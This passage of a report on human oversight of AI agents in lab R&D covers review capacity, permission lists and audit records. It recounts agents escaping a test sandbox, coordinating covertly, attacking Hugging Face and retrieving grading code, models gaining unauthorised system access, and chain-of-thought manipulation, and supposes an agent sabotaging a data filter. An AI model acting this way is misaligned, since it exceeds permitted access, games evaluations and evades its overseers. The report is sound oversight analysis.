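Outsiders can so far check only part of this account. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers, discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

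### OpenAI: more agents for each researcher

OpenAI's August figure was about three agent-workdays for each human workday. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's report on the company's November update. More than two-thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. At the October average, a researcher who spent an eight-hour day watching agents could give each hour of their work about ten and a half minutes.

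Researchers' use of agents varies widely around the average. In August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices outside customers pay, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, and the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The researchers with the most agents to supervise presumably have the least time for each, though spending doesn't measure risk. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measure the growth in text and report that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

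The agents need less help than they did. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks they finished without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight. The mix of tasks changed over that time, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. In October, agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

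These rates vary by research task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of training-run checks but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. A supervisor who expected the average success rate on every task would review the training-run checks too much and the inference code too little.

In its September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. That is reasonable when measuring success, but it excludes the cases that matter most for supervision. If nobody can tell whether an agent's experiment worked, a person has to decide what to believe about it. OpenAI's figures don't show how often people intervene in such cases or whether they should.

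OpenAI also states that its staff set the research priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide on scaling up, pausing and releasing models. There is some evidence for this claim, since high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. But the company measured that fraction in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and a decision can take very few of them. An agent can recommend a direction for a month of experiments in one sentence, which a researcher can adopt with a one-word reply.

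Agents also appear to contribute to research ideas. For the November report, OpenAI interviewed researchers about where ideas came from. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. People could still be making every decision, but choosing from options that agents had helped to draw up.

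In a survey included in the same report, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. Clymer and colleagues set their deadline for understanding at the point where losing its agents would hurt a laboratory more than losing half its technical staff. The survey question differs from that test and the answers are guesses, but they suggest that the deadline is close, if it hasn't already passed.

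OpenAI's release of mathematical results from an internal model shows how hard it is to check agents' output in bulk. The company published the results on 6 October, many of them with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Any review before the release had missed the error. Anyone could check those manuscripts because they were public, but only people inside OpenAI can check its training recipes.

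### When people noticed in July, and what they stopped

The July incidents at OpenAI tested whether people could interrupt agents that were seriously misbehaving. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

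OpenAI shut down its training service the next day, 20 July. The company reacted quickly, but the agents had already reached the grading code. Its supervision had therefore detected and limited the problem without preventing it.

The two-week pause that followed covered only reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to deploy. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, and some stayed paused. Models of the Astra class kept running between 20 July and 6 August, but most of that computing power went into testing the new safety and security measures. A laboratory's willingness to pause is therefore hard to judge without knowing which models and kinds of training the pause covers, and how the hardware is used in the meantime. OpenAI also extended its monitoring and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

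This is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders can stop expensive work and sometimes will. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary reviewer's authority. Stopping training after agents have attacked another company is easier to defend than holding back a colleague's training recipe because the reward looks odd.

The public may also hear about only some of the incidents. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose the takeover.

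On 30 July, Anthropic also reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's response included real-time monitoring, hardened test environments and stricter controls on training, according to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). Like OpenAI, Anthropic mainly improved its automated controls. That makes sense when agents act faster than people can read, but it makes people more dependent on the monitors.

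### What the monitors can see

AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Developers often build these monitors from their own models. A monitor reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) or both, and may block an action or alert a person. At a laboratory that works this way, people do not see most of what agents do unless a monitor flags it.

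OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on the chain of thought, one of its main safety tools, was "progressively diminishing", Kahn reports. Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate what they write in it, and models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning at all. Pachocki has an interest in making OpenAI look responsible, but admitting that this tool is getting worse also reflects badly on the company.

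Independent evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute supports this. When the institute tests new models before release, it tracks the properties that make agents possible to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

This weakens the condition of information for a human reviewer. A reviewer who wants to know why an agent put the coding model's tests in a writable folder might find a sensible explanation in the agent's reasoning, but that explanation is weaker evidence than it would have been a year ago. The folder's permissions and the coding model's actual attempts are better evidence because the reviewer can inspect them without trusting the agent's account.

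### Atria Dawn's records, and the companies that publish less

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper from a smaller developer with contact addresses at Fudan University, gives the most detailed account of who decides what in a single project. It describes a model built on a 744-billion-parameter system from the Chinese company Z.ai. The team analysed its own development process using agent logs and 769 task records from 56 participants.

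The records distinguish proposing a method from choosing it, and diagnosing a difficulty from carrying out the revision, whereas a single automation rating would combine these roles. Agents frequently proposed methods and made the revisions, while people kept most of the final decisions. Anthropic's 26 per cent figure lacks this detail, because in a task that Claude "led", a person could have chosen among its proposals or accepted the first one.

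Participants judged that about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks would have been infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources. They may be wrong, since people are poor at imagining work they didn't do. If they're right, a person can't check that third of the work by redoing it, which is one traditional way of checking. Participants may still be able to understand the results, because a task can be infeasible just for lack of time.

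*Atria Dawn* argues for keeping people involved because experienced researchers can use their judgement to reject unpromising experiments before they are run, and because agents with the same assumptions may share blind spots. However, it also raises the concern that human involvement could become a "placebo". A research team may feel safer because a person signs each decision, even if it isn't any safer. According to the records, people made most of the final decisions, but that doesn't mean the project would have gone differently without them.

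Google DeepMind, Meta and the larger Chinese developers may not work in the same way. Google DeepMind has a voluntary safety framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. A framework sets out what a company intends to do about risk, so it can't replace figures on how many agents each researcher supervises, how often people step in, or what happens when they object.

### What staff say about the work

*When AI builds itself* includes anonymous comments from people at Anthropic. One had gone about five months without writing any code. Another said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. These comments can't establish how common such experiences are, but if the second is typical, agents do much of the evaluating as well as the building, and people are left with the first and last steps.

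A third employee said that on good days everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, but on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge described a similar problem in plant operators, who lost track of a process while automation ran it and then had to take over when the automation failed. Anthropic chose which comments to print, so they aren't a representative sample. But a company has little reason to invent or exaggerate a remark like this one, and the remark should make outsiders less willing to assume that people at Anthropic understand whatever they approve.

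OpenAI's interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", poor work produced in quantity. The complaints are encouraging in one way, because they show that the interviewees notice bad output. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage over AI in ideas would last.

Staff at both companies also rely less on one another. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments because attendance had fallen, and researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help. At Anthropic, an employee described each small favour now asked of Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration". This may be a safety problem, though neither company presents it as one. A colleague who helps to fix a script sees the experiment it belongs to and may ask why the tests are in a particular folder. No policy required those conversations,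 so nobody would record it as a loss of oversight if they stopped.

### The laboratories against the five conditions

In the table, "evidenced" means a measurement, a record or a documented event supports the claim. "Asserted" means the developer or its staff makes the claim. "Unreported" means these public accounts give no figure or example. The entries cover the people who approve agents' work, not the quality of the AI reviewers.

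| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Atria Dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Asserted: the company monitors agents' actions, but what reaches each approver is unreported | Asserted: monitoring expanded after July, though its chief scientist considers written reasoning less reliable | Evidenced in part: the team kept task records and agent logs |
| Understanding | Unreported, apart from staff remarks, some of them worrying | Unreported | Asserted: people supply research judgement |
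| Time | Evidenced: far more code per engineer. Unreported: time per approval | Evidenced: 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. Unreported: time per approval | Unreported |
| Authority | Asserted: an engineer decides whether to deploy a fix | Evidenced for the company, which paused training. Unreported for individual reviewers | Evidenced in part: people made most final decisions |
| Discrimination | Unreported | Unreported: the company counts interventions, but not the ones people should have made | Unreported |

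The evidence is best for authority, probably because using authority leaves traces such as a halted service or a recorded decision. The evidence on time is mostly unfavourable. It shows that each person has a growing amount of work to review, but not that anyone has enough hours to do so.

OpenAI's figures on interventions and the rate at which Anthropic's staff correct or take over from Claude come closest to measuring discrimination, but both depend on people noticing a problem. Suppose a team's interventions fall from 50 a month to 25, and its agents used to make 100 serious mistakes a month. If the agents now make 50, the team still catches half of them, but if they still make 100, it catches only a quarter. Interventions fall by the same amount in both cases, so the company would need to know how many mistakes people had approved to tell which had happened.

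## Deciding what a person must review, and carrying out the review

Nobody at a leading laboratory can read everything that its agents produce, so somebody has to choose which work a person reviews.

### How much one person can read

Suppose an engineer merged 150 lines of code a day in 2024 and a careful reader reads 300 lines an hour.

| Output per engineer | Lines a day | Time to read everything | Time to read the most critical 5% |
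|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | 150 | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 8 times as much | 1,200 | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| 45 times as much | 6,750 | 22.5 hours | 1.1 hours |

The multiple of 8 is Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026, and 45 is the third-quarter figure from its securities filing. The reading speed may be too fast, since Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk recommended at most 200 lines an hour in a 2009 study of programmers' reviews. At that speed, the times in the last row would be nearly 34 hours for everything and 1.7 hours for the critical 5 per cent.

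Developers elsewhere describe similar volumes. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one who went from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At 300 lines an hour, reading that much would take 7 to 13 hours every working day. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up.

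Counting lines of code somewhat exaggerates the problem. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) concludes from the eightfold figure that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagree. The number of decisions that deserve a person's attention has therefore probably grown much less than the number of lines, which is a reason to organize review around decisions rather than the volume of code.

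Reviewers couldn't keep up with a fixed percentage of the agents' output for long anyway. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents producing 1,000 tokens a second each would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read about 100 million words a day. The estimate counts the agents' reasoning as well as their results, and assumes very fast agents that are almost never idle. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the thousand readers could cover only about 1 per cent of the text.

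### Every step, at random, by risk or at gates

If a person must approve every step, nobody needs to predict which actions are dangerous, and the agent can't delete a database before someone has had a chance to object. The usual failure is approval fatigue. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

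Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who had not). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The comparison between code review and action approval is more reliable because the same people answered both questions.

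Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This may only mean that careful developers are careful in both respects, but it gives some support to permission requests that show exactly what will change. For most routine actions, it makes more sense to contain the agent than to ask a person for permission.

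Random sampling takes little effort, and an agent can't predict which of its work a person will read. Chan and colleagues suggest examining random selections of pull requests, data analyses and logs of how agents monitored training runs. A reviewer can also use a random sample to draw conclusions about the work that nobody read. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. If a reviewer read 40 of these fixes, chosen at random, and found no faults, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 7 per cent of all the fixes were faulty, provided they would have noticed any fault.

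Sampling is a poor way to stop individual faults, though. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 changes were harmful, and Reviewer A rejected 60 per cent of the harmful changes they read. If A reads 50 changes chosen at random, the sample will contain one harmful change on average, and more than a third of the time it will contain none.

Suppose A instead reads the 50 changes that look riskiest, and 16 of the 20 harmful ones are among them. A should now stop 9 or 10, and might stop more, because people find a larger share of faults when faults are common. But the other four harmful changes were classified as safe, so nobody will read them. The scoring program for the coding model could easily have been one of them, since reading tests from a folder looks routine. Having an agent label the risk of its own work makes this worse, because it may repeat the same misjudgment it made when writing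 the code.

A random sample of the supposedly safe changes can expose such mistakes. If A also reads 50 of the remaining 950, the chance of catching at least one of the four is about 12 per cent. Over ten similar batches, it rises to about 72 per cent. Sampling won't stop most misclassified changes, but the team will probably learn from it that its classification is wrong.

With gates, people review work only at certain points, such as the launch of a training run, where it can't continue without approval. The reviewer sees a finished proposal instead of fragments, just before it has consequences. However, the number of actions between human checkpoints grows with the length of the task, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading laboratory supervises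 its coding agents. An agent that works for two days may therefore reach its first checkpoint with a very large change. It can also do damage before then, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A gate can also be in the wrong place. In the laboratory that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed, AI code review mainly covers infrastructure and code close to live products, because researchers merge research code into the main codebase less consistently. A gate at the merge step would miss a script that someone runs from their own folder. It is safer to put the gate where the work takes effect, so that the training system rejects any unapproved dataset or reward, wherever the code came from.

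Approval gates suit the few decisions with serious consequences, and reviewing random samples suits most of the rest. But it is hard to tell which decisions are serious before one goes wrong.

### Finding the risky steps

Aviation and nuclear engineers have a method for this, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It looks for accidents that happen because people and machines interact badly, even when no single part has broken. Carlucci and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Oxford and the risk-management organisation SaferAI, applied it to their typical laboratory. The method has four steps:

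1. List the losses that the organisation can't accept, and the hazards (states of the system) that could lead to them. One of the six losses they identified was losing human control over the codebase. One of their eight hazards was that agents work faster than their overseers can detect problems and intervene.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to them. Here a safety team and a software engineer can each stop the agent, and the agent changes the codebase.
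3. For each control action, ask how it could cause harm. Someone might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long.
4. Look for reasons why each of these could happen.

In one example, a safety team stops an agent only after it has done harm. This can happen even when the monitor and the team both work as designed. The monitor's alert may have waited in a queue, or the team may have understood the alert but needed several people's permission to act. According to the public documents, a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent's session ends.

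The method can point to a specific check, as the coding model's reward shows. The control action is to hold back a change to the reward. A reviewer might fail to hold the change, hold it only after training has already shaped the model, or release it too soon because the early results look good. The next step is to work out why a competent reviewer would fail to hold it. One general cause on Carlucci and colleagues' list is that relevant information exists but doesn't appear in the view people normally use. In this case, the pull request shows the line that reads the tests but not who can write to the folder. The laboratory could therefore require every reward proposal to list the files that affect the score and who can change them, including the model in training.

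Another method, called FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), looks at how good controls wear down through ordinary work. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

- Controls drift together. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review rules stay the same while the number of pull requests grows. The same pressure to work faster weakens every control at once.
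- A new model arrives, but the monitors are still set up for the old one.
- Tests and documentation written by agents become the standard for judging later work by agents.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, then check whether the code does what the explanation describes. Carlucci and colleagues stress that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would be anchored in this way.

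The analysis relies on public documents, and nobody has confirmed that these patterns occur inside a laboratory. It doesn't rank the hazards, because ranking them would require incident records that only the laboratories have. A language model generated about 250 possible scenarios, and a second copy condensed them to about 30 types. Other analysts would probably have ended up with a different list. FRAM assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it can't account for a scheming agent. The results are best treated as possible hazards for a laboratory to check against its own systems and near misses.

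Trying the method would not take much work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends starting with one threat and assigning one or two people to it. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks, and much of the first analysis would be reusable.

### The permission list

A laboratory can turn the results into a permission list, which records what AI systems may do and how much human review each action needs. Chan and colleagues propose such lists as a way to measure automation. A company would record the normal level of review, and any notable exceptions, for actions such as modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models and reading sensitive data.

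The same document can govern the work as well as measure it. To decide which actions belong at the top, it helps to ask whether a mistake would be hard to undo and whether it would weaken the checks that might otherwise reveal it. At least one of these is true of each of the following five decisions, so each should need a full review by a named person.

| Decision | Why it belongs at the top |
|---|---|
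| Starting a large training run | It uses a great deal of computing power, and a flaw can pass to every model built on the result |
| Changing a reward or training data | The effects on the model may be hard to find and harder to remove |
| Changing evaluation code | A fault can make a bad model look good, which misleads every later reviewer |
| Changing monitoring settings | Nobody notices an alert that the system no longer sends |
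| Using a new model internally for the first time | Existing monitors and permissions were designed for a weaker model |

Lower on the list, an agent might run tests and small experiments in an isolated environment without asking anyone. It might merge code for ordinary internal tools after an AI review, with a person reading a random sample. Some actions should be unavailable to agents, such as changing their own permissions.

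The entries need precise limits. If "large" is defined by computing power per run, an agent could stay below the limit by splitting one run into ten, perhaps just because smaller jobs start sooner. A limit on the project's total computing power would prevent this. But Chan and colleagues also point out that entries that fit one company's systems very closely are hard to compare with another's.

A shared list matters because individuals differ widely in how much independence they give agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers about this for 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1 per cent. If laboratory staff differ in the same way, the review that a risky change gets may depend more on whose agent made it than on what it does. Developers who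 gave agents more independence didn't add safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

A written list can still be misleading. Chan and colleagues warn that a company may grant exceptions easily, or that the required approval may be perfunctory. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the list. Carlucci and colleagues found no one named in the public documents as responsible for the rules on what models may access. The documents did name someone who could allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no one with the matching power to restrict its use. Laboratories may have such people without saying so. The person responsible for the list should be able to tighten the rules as well as loosen them, set an end date for every exception, and review the whole list again whenever a new model arrives.

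Chan and colleagues also note that an action may need less oversight if AI systems become much more reliable at it than people. An action can therefore move down the list, but only on evidence about that action. An agent's good record at fixing software bugs is little evidence that it should choose training data.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends an "oversight card" stating who oversees what, with what access and authority. The card for each of the top five decisions would also need to name a substitute, because otherwise the decision will probably go to whoever is free when the reviewer is on holiday.

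### Reviewing a data filter

In this invented example, an agent proposes a new filter for the next model's training documents. The filter uses a classifier, a small model the agent built to score each document for quality, and discards any document that scores below a threshold. In a trial on 50 million documents, the filter discards 4 million. The agent has also trained two small models to compare results. The one trained on the filtered documents scores 63.0 on a reasoning benchmark, and the one trained on the full set scores 61.2. The agent submits 1,900 lines of code and a two-page memo recommending the filter. Because the proposal changes training data, it goes to a reviewer who had no part in the project.

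Before opening the memo, the reviewer spends ten minutes listing ways that any filter of this kind could go wrong. It might discard good documents along with the bad. The gain might be luck, since two training runs with the same recipe rarely score the same. Or the benchmark's questions might have influenced the classifier. People are less likely to follow a machine's answer when they have to think first, and the list gives the reviewer specific problems to look for that the agent didn't suggest.

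**Reading the critical code.** Most of the 1,900 lines are settings, logging and tests. The reviewer reads the 120 lines that decide which documents stay, using an AI reviewer's comments to help find them. This takes 24 minutes at 300 lines an hour. The code that trains the classifier doesn't use the benchmark, which removes one worry. But the classifier returns no score for very long documents, and a function in another file replaces the missing score with zero, which is below the threshold. The filter therefore discards all of these documents, whatever their quality. The tests pass because they use only short documents.

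**Inspecting discarded documents.** The reviewer writes a short script to draw 100 discarded documents at random and spends about half a minute on each. Seventy-one are spam or garbled text. The other 29 are good, and 24 of those are long documents such as court judgments and technical manuals. With a sample of this size, the true share of good documents among all discarded documents is probably between 21 and 39 per cent, so the filter probably removed about 0.8 to 1.6 million good documents. The six examples of discarded documents in the memo were all spam.

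**Rerunning one result.** The reviewer can't repeat all the agent's work, but can repeat the comparison on which the recommendation depends. The reviewer spends 15 minutes setting up both training runs from a clean copy of the code, with a different random starting point, and leaves them to run overnight. This time the gain is 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Two comparisons aren't enough to establish the true gain, but the difference between them shows that the memo relied too heavily on one result.

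**Asking about untested cases.** The reviewer asks how the two small models handle long documents, which the agent hasn't checked. The reviewer chooses a standard test from the laboratory's collection and has the agent run it. The score is 54 without the filter and 49 with it. The reasoning benchmark couldn't have shown this drop because all its questions are short.

The reviewer rejects the filter and logs the decision with the reasons for it. A new version must handle documents without a score separately, and it must come with a long-document test and three training runs on each side of the comparison. The reviewer will draw a fresh sample of discarded documents before approving the new version. If the reviewer had found nothing wrong, they would still have had to give reasons for approving the filter and note which parts of the code they hadn't read.

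The table compares this with a nominal approval of the same proposal.

| Step | Full review | Nominal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Lists possible faults before opening the memo | Opens the memo first and finds it convincing |
| Code | Reads the 120 lines that decide which documents stay | Scrolls through all 1,900 lines and sees that the tests pass |
| Removed documents | Reads 100 drawn at random | Reads the memo's six examples |
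| Main result | Repeats the comparison | Looks at the chart |
| Untested cases | Asks for a long-document test | Asks whether the agent is confident, and it replies that it is |
| Decision | Rejects the filter, with reasons and conditions | Writes "Looks good" |
| Reviewer's time | 134 minutes | 8 minutes |

The nominal reviewer could truthfully say they had looked at the code, the removed documents and the results. They had the same access and the same power to refuse.

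Even the full review could miss a rare fault. Suppose one discarded document in a thousand explained how to detect deception by AI systems, and the agent had designed the filter to remove such documents. A random sample of 100 would contain none of them about nine times in ten. To check for this, a reviewer would have to think of the subject and then search the discarded documents for it. This is one reason to choose reviewers who know what the laboratory's safety work depends on.

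### Whether people become the bottleneck

The full review took 134 minutes, about twice the 1.1 hours a day that an engineer would need to read the most critical 5 per cent of the code. Human review already limits Anthropic's output, and a laboratory that adds more of it could fall behind less careful competitors. Review also delays safety research, including work that might make agents easier to supervise. Saying that safety justifies any delay is not an adequate answer to this objection.

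Few decisions need a review like this one. A laboratory might change its training data many times a month, but it makes far more changes to charts, scripts and internal tools. The reviewer is also busy for only part of the time the project is delayed. In the example, most of the delay comes from overnight training runs, and the agent can do other work while it waits.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda published online, gives a more ambitious reply. It argues that calling people a bottleneck assumes they should judge the work only after agents have finished it, which makes removing people seem like the natural solution. It proposes that people instead guide the research as it happens. In exploratory research, each experiment builds on earlier ones, so one uncaught mistake can invalidate a whole branch of work, and the mistake gets harder to trace as the branch grows. In the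 filter example, someone could have taken a minute at the design stage to ask what would happen to documents that the classifier couldn't score. Finding the problem only after forty experiments had used the filtered data might mean repeating all forty.

This is a good argument, but nobody has measured how much time early guidance saves. The answer depends on four quantities. Let *g* be the hours of guidance per project, *q* the chance that a project contains a serious mistake, *e* the share of those mistakes that guidance prevents, and *R* the hours lost when someone discovers a mistake late. Guidance saves time on average if:

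*g* < *q* × *e* × *R*

Suppose guidance takes half an hour per project, one project in ten contains a serious mistake, guidance prevents half of these mistakes, and each mistake discovered late wastes 40 hours. Guidance then saves an average of two hours per project. But if only one project in fifty contains a serious mistake and guidance prevents a quarter of them, it saves an average of 12 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. Guidance might still be worthwhile if a mistake could harm people outside the laboratory, but it wouldn't make the research faster.

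There is some indirect evidence on *e*. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). A person can often spot the first two problems in a plan, before the agent writes any code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* also cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents mainly through instructions, approval of plans and checks on the results, rather than by reading every line.

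The filter's fault was different. The plan was reasonable, and the mistake was in how two functions handled a missing value. The right question might have prevented it, but nobody can count on asking it. Early guidance can therefore reduce the number of bad proposals that reach a gate, but it can't replace the gate. The person who guided the work also shouldn't approve it, since they will tend to see their own plan in the result.

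Guiding agents also takes attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers reported that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. A laboratory that asks researchers to guide more agents can't assume they will review as carefully afterwards.

Sometimes demand will still exceed capacity. If agents submit ten top-level proposals a week and the reviewers can handle eight, the backlog after ten weeks is twenty proposals, and everyone waiting has a reason to want quicker approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends shielding high-stakes review from time pressure, which in practice means postponing the launch if the review isn't finished. Carlucci and colleagues would have the laboratory slow its agents down, or hold back their output, until oversight catches up. The laboratory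 could also train more reviewers. If it does none of these, it should move some decisions down the permission list and state openly that nobody reviews them. Eight-minute approvals would also clear the backlog, but they would hide the fact that nobody was really reviewing those decisions.

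## Recording human involvement so that it can be checked

A code repository can record an eight-minute approval and a 134-minute review in the same way, with a name, a time and the word "approved". An outsider trying to tell them apart a year later needs a fuller record made at the time, because even insiders find it hard to reconstruct one afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic pieced together about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and documents to estimate how much of its research Claude led.

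Anthropic already logs its agents closely. It analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. These figures don't show what that person read or decided.

### What goes into an entry

Each entry should cover one contribution. Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose and effect, so it may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. If each pull request had its own entry, a team could split a risky change into pieces that look harmless, and no entry would describe the whole change. The entry should also record the risk class from the permission list, who directed the work and who reviewed it.

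The record should list every agent and AI reviewer involved, with exact model versions. If a version later turns out to be faulty, the laboratory can find everything it worked on. Agents also pass work to one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from source data to final effect, with one entry for each handoff between agents.

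The record of a review should list the evidence the reviewer could see and, separately, the evidence they opened. Software should record both, along with the time spent, because people may overestimate how carefully they read. The reviewer should add the questions they asked, the changes they demanded, their decision and the reasons for it, and any parts they didn't examine.

The entry stays open for later outcomes. For each defect, Chan and colleagues would record its severity and whether someone found it during review, between review and use, or after use began. Without this field, an outsider could study how people reviewed the work but not whether their decisions were good.

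Sometimes the truthful entry is "no human review". Bodkin and colleagues cite a July 2026 post in which Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, placed Anthropic at a stage where people manage development only by exception. A laboratory that works this way should have many such entries, which are more useful to an outsider than default approvals under somebody's name.

### Two entries for one data filter

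The table shows the entry for the data filter that the reviewer rejected, and the entry the same system would have produced for a nominal approval. The filter, names, model versions and later outcomes are invented.

| Field | Full review | Nominal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Quality filter for the next model's training documents, version 1 | Same |
| Risk class | Top level: changes training data | Same |
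| Directed by | R. Osei | Same |
| Agents and models | Research agent 4.1 wrote the code and memo; AI reviewer 2.3 commented on the code | Same |
| Available to the reviewer | Memo, 1,900 lines of code, test results, chart, 4 million discarded documents | Same |
| Opened | The 120 lines that decide which documents stay; 100 discarded documents, drawn by the reviewer's own script; the memo, after saving a list of possible faults | The memo, with its six examples; the chart; all 1,900 lines, in two minutes |
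| Time | 134 minutes: 10 listing possible faults, 24 on code, 50 on documents, 15 setting up a rerun, 35 on the memo, script, questions and decision | 8 minutes |
| Questions | Asked how the filter affects long documents; a test scored 49 with it and 54 without | Asked whether the agent was confident; it replied that it was |
| Changes demanded | Handle unscored documents separately; add a long-document test; do three training runs on each side | None |
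| Decision and reasons | Rejected: 29 of 100 discarded documents were good, missing scores became zeros, and the gain fell from 1.8 to 0.7 points in the rerun | Approved: "Looks good" |
| Not examined | Most of the settings, logging and tests | Blank |
| Signature | L. Marin, with date and time: "I reviewed the selection code and a random sample of discarded documents" | L. Marin, with date and time: "Approved" |
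| Later outcome | Version 2 passed the long-document test, and the reviewer approved it after drawing a fresh sample | After training, the model did badly on long documents; severity high; cause traced to the missing scores |

An outsider can tell that the approval was nominal without knowing anything about L. Marin. Reading 1,900 lines at 300 lines an hour would take more than six hours, not two minutes, and the only discarded documents L. Marin opened were the agent's six examples.

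The full entry should link to the 100 sampled documents, the sampling script and the rerun. An auditor can then read the same documents and count the good ones, instead of trusting the reviewer's figure.

### Signatures with a meaning

American drug manufacturers must already follow rules for electronic signatures, set out in 21 CFR Part 11 (eCFR, *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". Each signature belongs to one person, who can't lend it to anyone else. It must stay linked to its record so that nobody can easily copy it to another record.

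When a signature comes with a statement of what it means, other evidence can contradict that statement. If Cigna's doctors had signed every denial under the words "I reviewed this patient's file", their average of 1.2 seconds per denial would have shown that they were signing false statements. A laboratory could use separate signatures for "I directed this work", "I reviewed the selection code" and "I authorise this training run".

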